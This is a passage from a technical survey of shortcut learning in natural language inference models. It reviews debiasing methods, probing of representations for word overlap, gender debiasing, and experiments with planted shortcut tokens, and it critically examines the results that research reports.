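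Rajaee and colleagues ran the text experiment closest to the missing one. They removed minority examples from the forgettable set used in second-round training and kept everything else. The table shows accuracy on the two halves of HANS.

| Second-round training set | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 98.5 | 29.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
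| All forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Without the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap | 93.2 | 50.3 | 92.1 | 66.1 |
| Without the 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap | 93.5 | 51.1 | 95.9 | 60.8 |

Even without the 6,350 pairs, BERT kept about four fifths of its gain on the non-entailed half, and RoBERTa kept about three fifths. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that minority examples are not the main reason the method works. That seems right for the second round, though the effect is not zero. The deletions also moved scores on the two halves in opposite directions, which looks like a change in the threshold for answering "entailment". BERT's *d′*, the measure of separation used earlier, stays at about 1.5 in all three second-round conditions, while RoBERTa's rises from 1.70 to 2.01 without the 6,350 pairs. The deleted pairs seem mainly to have made the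 models answer "entailment" less often.

This is consistent with Tu and colleagues' findings, because both models had already trained on all of MNLI, including the exceptions, before the second round. They could have learned from the exceptions in the first round and needed the second only to start using what they had learned. Deleting the exceptions from both rounds would show whether this explanation is right.

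### What is lost when majority examples count for less

If the few exceptions matter so much, it may seem harmless to discount everything else. The finding by Amirkhani and Pilehvar that BERT often does not follow the bias-only model is a reason to doubt this. They took the examples that both an ordinary BERT and a bias-only model classify correctly, and asked whether the two rely on the same words. To measure how much a word matters to a model, they removed it and recorded the change in the model's raw score for the correct label:

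effect of word *j* = score(*x*) − score(*x* without word *j*)

This gives each model a list of numbers for every example, and the cosine similarity of the two lists measures how alike the models' decisions are. Amirkhani and Pilehvar set the threshold for "different" with the help of two annotators, who judged 1,000 examples by hand. In at least 92% of comparisons between an example the annotators judged similar and one they judged different, the cosine similarity was higher for the first.

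A hypothesis-only model and BERT both classified 5,381 held-out MNLI examples correctly, but they relied on different words in 1,723 of them (32%). The share was also 32% with TinyBERT as the bias-only model, and it was close to half on FEVER. In one example, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, the words a careful reader would compare.

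For MNLI, this is between a sixth and a fifth of all held-out examples. If the training data is similar, discounting such examples might partly explain why debiasing lowers accuracy on ordinary data. The problem also varies by label. In most settings, the two models differed most on entailed pairs and supported claims, and least on contradictions and refuted claims, where BERT relied on much the same cues as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest discounting supported claims less.

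They did not train a model with such weights, so the drawback remains an inference. They also note that a main model that ignores the bias-only model's cue may use a different shortcut. Removing a word can also produce an odd sentence, and a model's output on that sentence only roughly indicates how it processes the original.

### Adding minority examples

The opposite experiment adds examples that break the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that adding a small number of HANS examples to the training data greatly improves scores on HANS, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for PAWS. The HANS result is weak because its templates are so easy to learn. Generating more varied examples is a harder test.

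Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs. They discarded pairs whose label a strong classifier doubted, and then filtered out those that would strengthen a shortcut. For a feature *x* and a label *l*, they measured the strength of the shortcut as

*z* = (*p̂*(*l* | *x*) − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/*n*)

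where *n* is the number of examples with the feature and *p̂*(*l* | *x*) is the share of them with that label. If the three labels were equally common among examples with the feature, *z* would be near 0. McCoy and colleagues' counts for complete overlap, 2,158 entailed pairs out of 2,419, give a *z* of about 58. Their features included single words, word pairs, sentence length, overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.

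When Wu and colleagues applied the filter to pairs from a generator trained on SNLI in the usual way, it removed about 85% of them, because the generator had learned SNLI's shortcuts. They then trained the generator to avoid such pairs. The table shows BERT-base's results after training on the new data, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 382,702 | 54.4 | 83.9 |
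| Original MNLI plus filtered new pairs | 744,326 | 62.6 | 84.7 |
| Filtered MNLI plus filtered new pairs | 744,200 | 67.7 | 82.6 |

Keeping all the original data raised both scores, which the training losses described earlier rarely do. Filtering the original data as well gave a larger gain on HANS but a lower MNLI score. However, the baseline is low for BERT, HANS scores varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 5.9 points in the second row), and the new datasets are almost twice as large. The filter also removes majority examples in addition to letting exceptions in. These runs therefore show that changing the balance of the data helps, but they do not isolate the effect of the added exceptions. Adding the new pairs to product-of-experts training raised its HANS score from 63.4% to 68.8%, though each figure comes from a single run.

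Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, added more targeted exceptions. He first looked for word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times with contradiction and never with another label. A large language model then rewrote the premises of examples containing these word pairs so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed the premise by moving the boys' trampoline indoors. Two language models had to approve each new example.

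The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original example and its rewrite correctly. A model that reads only the hypothesis must score 0%, because it gives both the same label. Further training on the rewritten examples and their originals raised the consistency of ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly drawn each epoch, gave the same consistency and an SNLI accuracy of 88.4%.

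Román Jaimes attributes the loss to forgetting. Part of it may simply be due to having fewer neutral examples, which make up only a sixth of the rewritten set, compared with a third of SNLI. The same procedure also produced both the training and test pairs, so the gain is evidence about these particular cues and this style of rewriting, but provides little evidence about word overlap.

Mislabeled pairs are a risk whenever a machine writes the exceptions. *Peel, Don't Whack* calculates how many of them a simplified linear model can tolerate. Let *p* be the probability that the real feature agrees with the label, and suppose that the edits break every shortcut except one, which is right with probability ρ. The model still classifies every group correctly (where the real feature is intact) as long as the share of edits that changed the real feature but kept the old label stays below

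δ* = (*p* − ρ) / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is under 6%. If the edits break every shortcut, 0.5 replaces ρ and the limit rises to 50%. Errors are therefore most harmful when the added examples leave a strong shortcut intact.

### Fitting the exceptions without learning a rule

A model may not learn the real rule even when its training data includes minority examples. It can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize each exception, for instance by recognizing an unusual name or phrase in it. The training loss then falls to zero, so further training no longer pushes the model toward the real rule.

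Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove that this can happen in a linear model with two labels. Each input has three parts: a real feature that depends on the label, a shortcut that usually agrees with the label, and noise that is different for every example. In their simulation the shortcut is right 90% of the time and is five times as large as the real feature, so the model learns it first. The model reaches perfect training accuracy with or without the noise. Without it, the model can fit the exceptions, where the shortcut is wrong, only by using the real feature, and it then classifies new examples correctly. With enough noise, it uses the noise to identify each exception and still follows the shortcut on new examples.

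Their remedy, memorization-aware training, closely resembles product of experts. It adds the logarithm of a second model's probabilities to the main model's scores during training:

loss = −log softmax(*f*(*x*) + log *p*ₕₒ(· | *x*))ᵧ

Here *f*(*x*) stands for the main model's scores, and *p*ₕₒ for an example's predictions from a network that did not train on that example. Bayat and colleagues train two networks, each on half the data, use each to make predictions for the other half, and then calibrate those predictions. An ordinary bias-only model can memorize an exception and give its correct label a high probability, so the debiasing loss treats the exception as an easy example. Held-out predictions avoid this problem because they come from a network that never trained on the exception and so can't have memorized it.

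Two of the four datasets in the paper are text. On MNLI, accuracy on the worst group rose from 67.9% to 73.0%, while average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.6%. On CivilComments, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%, although the gain was larger (69.5% to 74.0%) when Bayat and colleagues used group labels to decide when to stop training. The evidence that the method reduces memorization comes only from images. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a model's confidence in each training example depends on having trained on it. With ordinary training, this dependence was greater for minority images than for majority images. Memorization-aware training reduced it and made it similar for the two groups.

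Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tried to confine memorization to particular neurons. In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, they had to switch off fewer neurons to change its answer on a minority image than on a majority one, which suggests that it had memorized the minority images. Their method gives each training example a few neurons of its own alongside the shared ones, then switches off the example-specific neurons at test time. With BERT on MNLI, where the groups combine the label with the presence of negation, accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.4% to 70.3%. That result is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of more than two points, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. In the same comparison, where methods could not use group labels even to choose settings, Just Train Twice scored 65.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

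Fazla and Hashemi delete majority examples instead. They train one network to rely heavily on the shortcut and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained, then add up each example's loss over training in each network. A high total in the first network marks a likely minority example, while a high total in the second marks an example whose real feature is hard to learn. They keep the likely minority examples first, fill the remaining places from the majority, and train an ordinary model on this subset, which is 10% of the data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds and from 56.6% to 83.4% on a set of colored digits. All four of their main benchmarks consist of images. So small a subset may not be enough for language, since BERT did badly on MNLI when it trained only on forgettable examples.

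For MNLI itself, the training curves of Tu and colleagues are evidence that BERT does more than memorize its training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen high-overlap non-entailed pairs kept improving until about the tenth epoch, which memorization alone would not explain. But the training loss on such pairs kept falling for at least five more epochs without further gains on unseen ones, so BERT may have learned what it could from these exceptions before memorizing the rest.

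## Probing internal representations for the shortcut

The tests described so far use only a model's answers. Researchers can also measure how easily a simple classifier can detect the word-overlap shortcut from the vector *R*(*x*) that a model computes for a pair of sentences. In most of the models that Mendelson and Belinkov debiased, this became easier, whereas removing word overlap from the representation would have made it harder.

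### How a probe measures extractability

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer. To probe for overlap, a researcher freezes the model, runs many sentence pairs through it and stores the vector *z* = *R*(*x*) for each. The probe then learns weights *w* and a constant *c* so that

P(overlap | *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *z* + *c*))

is close to 1 when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and close to 0 otherwise. Only *w* and *c* change during this training. The simplest measure of extractability is the probe's accuracy on held-out pairs.

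A probe's accuracy can mislead, because the probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed this by comparing part-of-speech tagging with a control task that gives each word a random tag. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorizing them. On the lowest layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

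Their alternative is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a probe can learn the labels from a few examples, the message is short. One way to compute this length is online coding, which sends the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe, at a cost of log₂ *K* bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent:

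*L* = *t*₁ · log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

Here *t*₁ is the size of the first block, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Compression compares this length with the cost of sending all *n* labels without a probe:

compression = *n* · log₂ *K* / *L*

Suppose a researcher probes two models for overlap, using 800 pairs, half of which have the feature. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 800 bits. In the table's invented example, the probe gives the correct label the same probability throughout each block.

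| Block | Pairs | Model A, probability | Model A, bits | Model B, probability | Model B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.65 | 62 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | 800 | | 192 | | 256 |

The two probes end up equally good, but the probe learns faster from model A's representations, so compression is 4.2 for model A and 3.1 for model B. On ELMo's lowest layer, compression was 29.5 for the real tags and 16.9 for the random ones, even though accuracy was higher for the random tags. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

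### Overlap becomes easier to read after debiasing

Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes for three features: whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words (overlap), whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negation words. They built probing sets for all three features from MNLI and SNLI, and another for negation from FEVER. Each set has equal numbers of examples with and without the feature, so a probe can't beat chance by always predicting the same label.

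They debiased BERT-base with product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization. The bias-only model was a classifier on hand-picked features, a BERT trained on a small sample of the data, or TinyBERT. In some versions, they trained it jointly with the main model. They trained every model with five random seeds. The table gives the averages for overlap on MNLI, along with accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that reorder the premise's words.

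| Model | Bias-only model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | – | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Product of experts, joint | hand-picked features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
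| Focal loss, joint | hand-picked features | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Focal loss | small sample | 4.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |
| Confidence regularization | small sample | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of pretrained BERT makes overlap much easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes it even easier. The two models with the highest HANS scores also have the highest compression. Results for the subsequence feature are similar. Compression rises from 3.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, while accuracy on the matching HANS pairs rises from 6.5% to as much as 57.6%.

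The compression values look too high. BERT with random weights gets 1.4, but a well-calibrated probe that is right 60% of the time could reach at most about 1.24. The numerator may have been in bits and the denominator in natural-log units, which would inflate every value by a factor of 1.44 and give pure guessing a score of 1.44. This would not affect comparisons between models.

A more serious worry is that the probe might predict overlap from the model's answer. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, 89% of MNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of other pairs. A probe given only the correct label could therefore detect overlap about 78% of the time. This might explain some of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. But Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they probed examples that all had the same label, so it probably doesn't explain the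 further increase from debiasing.

### Does stronger debiasing encode the shortcut more?

Mendelson and Belinkov go further and argue that the shortcut is easier to extract from models that were debiased more successfully. They correlated each debiased model's compression with its gain over ordinary training on a relevant challenge set.

| Feature | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
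| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Negation | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each rests on only six to eight models. None would be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 with eight models, 0.755 with seven and 0.81 with six. The rows share many models, so the seven results are not independent. For overlap and subsequence, success is measured only by accuracy on non-entailed pairs, which rises whenever a model answers "entailment" less often.

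Confidence regularization is the main reason the correlation for overlap on MNLI is so low. It has one of the highest compressions in the table above but the smallest gain on HANS. Without it, the averages in that table would give a correlation of about 0.7 instead of 0.3. Its loss may explain this pattern, because the softened targets encourage the main model to detect overlap.

Varying only the strength of debiasing gives better evidence. Mendelson and Belinkov trained models on MNLI using debiased focal loss with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequence, which means both features became easier to extract. Some of the increase at high γ may come from the reversed shortcut described earlier, which a model can use only if it detects overlap.

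Debiasing might make all information easier to extract from a model's representations, not just the shortcut. To check, Mendelson and Belinkov ran nine probes from SentEval, a collection of tests for linguistic properties such as tense and the number of the subject. The debiased models had slightly higher average compression than ordinarily fine-tuned models on all nine probes. The increase was between 1% and 7% on eight of them, for example from 1.83 to 1.96 for the number of the subject. On the ninth, sentence length, the ordinary models varied too much to compare. Compression for overlap rose by 13% to 53%, so the effect is mostly specific to the shortcut.

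### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Negation on MNLI was the only case with a negative correlation. Compression rose in every debiased model, from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but accuracy on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong barely changed, from 76.7% after ordinary training to between 75.6% and 77.8% after debiasing. Because the gains varied so little, the correlation means little. But the results do show that these losses can make a shortcut easier to extract from the representations without making the model more robust to it. The same happened on SNLI, where focal loss with TinyBERT raised compression for negation from 3.48 to 5.13 and left accuracy on the hard examples at 80.5%. On FEVER, compression rose only slightly, from 2.97 to at most 3.31.

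On SNLI, two debiased models encoded overlap less clearly than the ordinary one. Compression was 4.6 after ordinary training, 4.2 with confidence regularization and 4.1 with focal loss and a frozen TinyBERT. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs still rose from 48.4% to 62.0% with confidence regularization and to 55.7% with focal loss. The drops in compression are about as large as the variation between runs, but they are enough to show that debiasing does not always make overlap easier to extract.

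Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the comparison with TinyBERT as the bias-only model for every method. On MNLI, compression for overlap rose from 3.29 to 3.68 with both reweighting and product of experts, and to 4.34 with confidence regularization. Compression also rose for all three methods on SNLI, where confidence regularization had been one of Mendelson and Belinkov's exceptions, so that exception may depend on the bias-only model.

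Lyu and colleagues also developed a method that acts on the representation directly. Its loss pulls together the vectors of examples that have the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, and pushes apart those of examples that have different labels but similar shortcut features. On MNLI, this lowered compression for overlap to 2.79 and raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. The HANS figure somewhat overstates the gain, because it is the best of five settings that scored between 64.9% and 68.3%. Still, a model can do better on HANS while encoding overlap less clearly, so robustness does not require the increase seen under the other methods.

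Even this method did not remove the shortcut. A probe could still detect overlap with 85% accuracy, compared with 77% for Mendelson and Belinkov's pretrained BERT. A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the vector's entries captures, so lower compression could also mean that the model stores overlap in a more complicated form.

### Information that a model encodes but does not use

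The input text determines whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so debiasing cannot give a model new information about this overlap. It can only change how easily a probe can detect the overlap from the model's representation. High compression therefore does not prove that the model relies on overlap.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property it encodes by removing the property from the model's vectors and checking whether its predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did clearly better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

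Researchers removed information from BERT's internal representations and measured how well it could still predict words. A probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). A probe could detect detailed part-of-speech information with 89.5% accuracy, and removing it reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

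The result also depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its score by about one point, so BERT seems to use that information slightly in this setting. These figures describe only the representation that feeds BERT's word-prediction layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

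A debiased model might therefore keep overlap in its representation without using it. It might also use overlap better than before, though none of these experiments tests this. Detecting overlap could help a model handle minority examples, because overlap indicates which kind of evidence matters. The answer depends mostly on who did what to whom when two sentences share all their words, and more on synonyms and background knowledge when they share few. A less favorable possibility is that the main model learns to cancel the bias-only model's predictions, which would also require it to represent overlap.

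Mendelson and Belinkov also allow that greater extractability may be benign, and say their negation probe cannot show whether a model has learned something subtler about what negation means. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to remove overlap information from a debiased model and test it on minority examples. If the model needs that information to handle them, its accuracy should fall.

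### Gender debiasing that only affected the last layer

Extractability has proved a useful warning sign in work on gender. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their study concerns social prejudice rather than a dataset shortcut in the sense used here, but it uses the same kind of probe. They debiased the training data either by deleting names and gendered words (scrubbing) or by equalizing the numbers of women and men in each occupation, which they did by dropping examples (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling).

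To measure bias in the predictions, the researchers calculated how much more often the model recognized each occupation for women than for men, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. They then froze every layer except the last, retrained that layer on the original data and measured the correlation again. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Training data | Compression for gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
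|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced bias in the model's predictions by far the most, but gender remained nearly as easy to extract from the representations as before, and retraining the last layer restored most of the bias. Scrubbing made gender much harder to extract, and retraining hardly changed the model's bias. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial when it lowers bias in the predictions but leaves gender easy to extract. In their clearest demonstration, they trained only a classification layer on the subsampled data, without fine-tuning RoBERTa. The bias measure was 0.15, although the representations could not have changed.

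Compression tracked bias more closely on their second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. It explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, and 71% after retraining. On occupation prediction, it explained only 5% of the variation in the bias measure used in the table, and 30% after retraining.

Orgad and colleagues note that their findings differ from Mendelson and Belinkov's, since some of their methods lowered extractability and others raised it, but they leave the reason open. One likely factor is that scrubbing deletes gender cues from the training text, while the losses Mendelson and Belinkov tested leave every sentence intact. Another is how the feature relates to the task. Fine-tuning on occupations lowered compression for gender from 10.12 to 4.12, whereas fine-tuning on MNLI raised compression for overlap. A model can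 usually identify someone's occupation without knowing their gender, but comparing two sentences requires matching their words. High extractability is therefore a clearer warning sign for gender than for overlap. In both cases, further training could exploit the information that remains available to the last layer.

### Testing use by editing the sentences

Another way to test whether a model uses a shortcut is to change the input, and *UNMASK* describes an automated procedure for this. GPT-4o lists possible surface patterns in the training data and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. Statistical tests on MNLI then select ten patterns that predict a label. GPT-4o edits sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for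 the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For BERT, removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. RoBERTa barely reacted to three patterns that BERT used, all of them combinations of words that predict contradiction. Both models trained on the same data, so correlations in that data could not have revealed this difference.

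The tenth pattern combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Of the ten, it is the most strongly associated with a label, yet *UNMASK* classifies it as unused by both models. That conclusion is too strong, because the test had only 27 edited pairs, and removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns classified as used.

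The edits also changed the correct label in five of 50 NLI pairs checked by hand, usually toward neutral. If a tenth of all edits change the label, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to ten points. Label changes cannot explain why the three word combinations affected BERT but not RoBERTa, because both models were tested on the same edits. But they could explain much of the effect of overlap, which appeared in both models. The procedure also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the drop for any one pattern is an upper limit on its effect.

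*UNMASK* used these edits to measure how much debiasing reduces BERT's use of the verified patterns. Product of experts reduced the average effect of removing the patterns by 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points across three seeds. This is more direct evidence of lower reliance than a HANS score, but it also suggests that much of the reliance remains. Mendelson and Belinkov found that product of experts made overlap easier to extract from the model's representations on MNLI, although their BERT models and bias-only models differed from those in *UNMASK*. If both results hold for the same model, it uses overlap less after debiasing but encodes it more clearly.

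*UNMASK* also tests deep feature reweighting, which freezes the encoder and retrains only the last layer, here on data with equal numbers of examples for each combination of pattern and label. Because the encoder was frozen, every shortcut remained exactly as extractable as before, yet the effect of the edits fell by 62.3%, slightly more than with product of experts. But the retrained BERT lost 3.4 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on the worst group, defined by label and the presence of negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. A model can therefore respond less to a shortcut and still do worse on the examples that contradict it.

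## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Editing real sentences to remove a shortcut can change the correct label, because cues such as word overlap depend on what the sentences mean. Researchers can avoid this by planting an artificial shortcut, such as a token at the start of each hypothesis that usually matches the label. At test time, they choose the token at random. With three labels, a model that ignores the token will pick the label the token indicates a third of the time. A higher rate shows that the model relies on the token, and a lower rate shows that it treats the token as evidence against that label. Researchers still use this design with large language models. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) adds an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct" to mathematical solutions that a model grades.

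Planted shortcuts don't closely resemble real ones. A model can ignore a meaningless token without losing useful information, but it has to match words to compare two sentences. Planted tokens are also far more common than many real cues. Every example in some of these datasets has one, while complete word overlap occurs in under 1% of MNLI pairs. The experiments can therefore show how a training loss fails, but not how often it fails on real data.

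### Three kinds of planted token

Clark and colleagues added "0", "1" or "2" to the start of every MNLI hypothesis, with one digit for each label. Their bias-only model saw only this token, and their main model was a recurrent network, not BERT. They built three versions of the data:

- In Indicator, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label.
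- In Dependent, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is reliable. In 80% of examples the end token is "0" and the first token is right 90% of the time. In the rest, the end token is "1" and the first token is random.

The first figure in each cell is accuracy with random tokens, and the second is accuracy with tokens that predict the label as they did in training. A model that ignores the tokens should score the same on both.

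| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

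On Indicator, ordinary training loses 9.6 points because of the planted token, and all the methods recover 6 to 7.4 of them. But most of the methods reduce reliance on the token without eliminating it. Product of experts and the plain learned-mixin still score 5 points higher when the token is informative. The entropy penalty cuts this gap to about a point, though Clark and colleagues chose its strength using test data.

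Reweighting does little on Excluder because it gives nearly all examples the same weight. The bias-only model gives 3% to the label that the token usually rules out and about 48.5% to each of the others. Reweighting therefore gives 97% of the examples a weight of about 0.515 and the exceptions a weight of 0.97. This raises the exceptions' share of the weighted data from 3% to 5.5%, but the token stays informative unless that share reaches a third. On Indicator, reweighting lowers the share of examples with a matching token from 80% to 47%, much closer to a third. Product of experts avoids the problem on Excluder because it uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels, including the one the token usually rules out, while reweighting uses only the probability of the correct label.

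### Why the main model subtracts the shortcut

Product of experts fails on Dependent in a different way, because the main model learns to predict against the shortcut. When the end token marks the first token as random, the main model gives the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

The cause is that the main model sees the end token and the bias-only model doesn't. The first token is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3 of the training examples, or about 79%. The bias-only model therefore gives the indicated label 0.79 and the others 0.107 each, whatever the end token is. When the end token is "1", the correct probabilities given the tokens alone are a third each. Training scores only the product of the two models, so the main model has to cancel the bias-only model's preference by dividing it out:

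(1/3)/0.787 : (1/3)/0.107 : (1/3)/0.107

After rescaling, this gives the indicated label about 6% and the others 47% each. Multiplying by the bias-only probabilities restores the uniform distribution, so the training loss is the lowest achievable from the tokens. The bias-only model is removed at test time, leaving only the subtraction. The measured average of 22.5% is well above 6%, probably because the sentences usually determine the answer.

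When the end token is "0", the same calculation gives the indicated label a probability of 55%, so the main model should still lean toward the shortcut. It can therefore undercorrect on some inputs and overcorrect on others. This may explain why product of experts still scores 13 points higher on Dependent when the tokens are informative.

The learned-mixin solves this with a gate that adjusts how much the bias-only model counts. The gate is 0.00 where the first token is random and averages 1.91 elsewhere. When the gate is 0, the main model has no bias-only prediction to cancel, and it gives the label indicated by the token a probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased figure. Where the token is reliable, a gate of about 1.45 would raise the bias-only model's probability from 0.79 to the correct 0.90, so the learned gate gives the shortcut somewhat too much weight.

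MNLI may contain a similar dependence. About half of the exceptions to the overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues counted have negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A main model could use this negation to predict when an overlap-only model is likely to be wrong, and then subtract that model's prediction. But Dependent is unusually favorable to the learned-mixin, because a single token marks where the shortcut fails. Most exceptions in real data have no such marker, and the learned-mixin gained least on HANS.

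### Less knowledge of the shortcut, and fewer exceptions

Clark et al. gave the bias-only model exactly the planted token. He et al. tested a harder case on SNLI, in which they assumed only that the shortcut was somewhere in the hypothesis. They began each hypothesis with the name of a label and "and". At a cheating rate of 90%, the prefix gave the correct label in 90% of examples and a random one in the rest. A model trained normally at that rate lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random prefixes. Their version of product of experts, with a hypothesis-only bias model, lost at most about 5 points at any rate they report on below 100%. But it started from a lower baseline, because a hypothesis-only model also captures some useful information, which the main model then tends to learn less well.

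Another experiment used an ideal bias-only model, which is certain on every example whose prefix was deliberately set to the true label and gives all labels equal probability on the rest. Debiasing with this model amounts to deleting the planted examples and training normally on the others. This did better than ordinary training, although accuracy still fell at high cheating rates because few examples were left. No classifier that sees only the prefix could match this ideal model, because it couldn't tell whether the prefix was copied from the true label or chosen at random.

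At a cheating rate of 100%, every method performs at chance on the test set. Product of experts fails because, without minority examples, a perfect bias-only model leaves the main model with no gradient.

Sanh and colleagues planted a digit in 20,000 MNLI examples and trained their bias-only model, TinyBERT, on them in the ordinary way, with no information about the shortcut. Once the digit indicated the correct label in at least 60% of the examples, product of experts lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary training, so TinyBERT had evidently learned the shortcut. Sanh and colleagues also report that TinyBERT's test accuracy fell to 0% when the digit was correct in 90% of the training examples. This doesn't fit their description of the test digits as random, because a model that followed random digits would be right a third of the time. The test digits may always have indicated a wrong label,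 which would make the test harsher than described.

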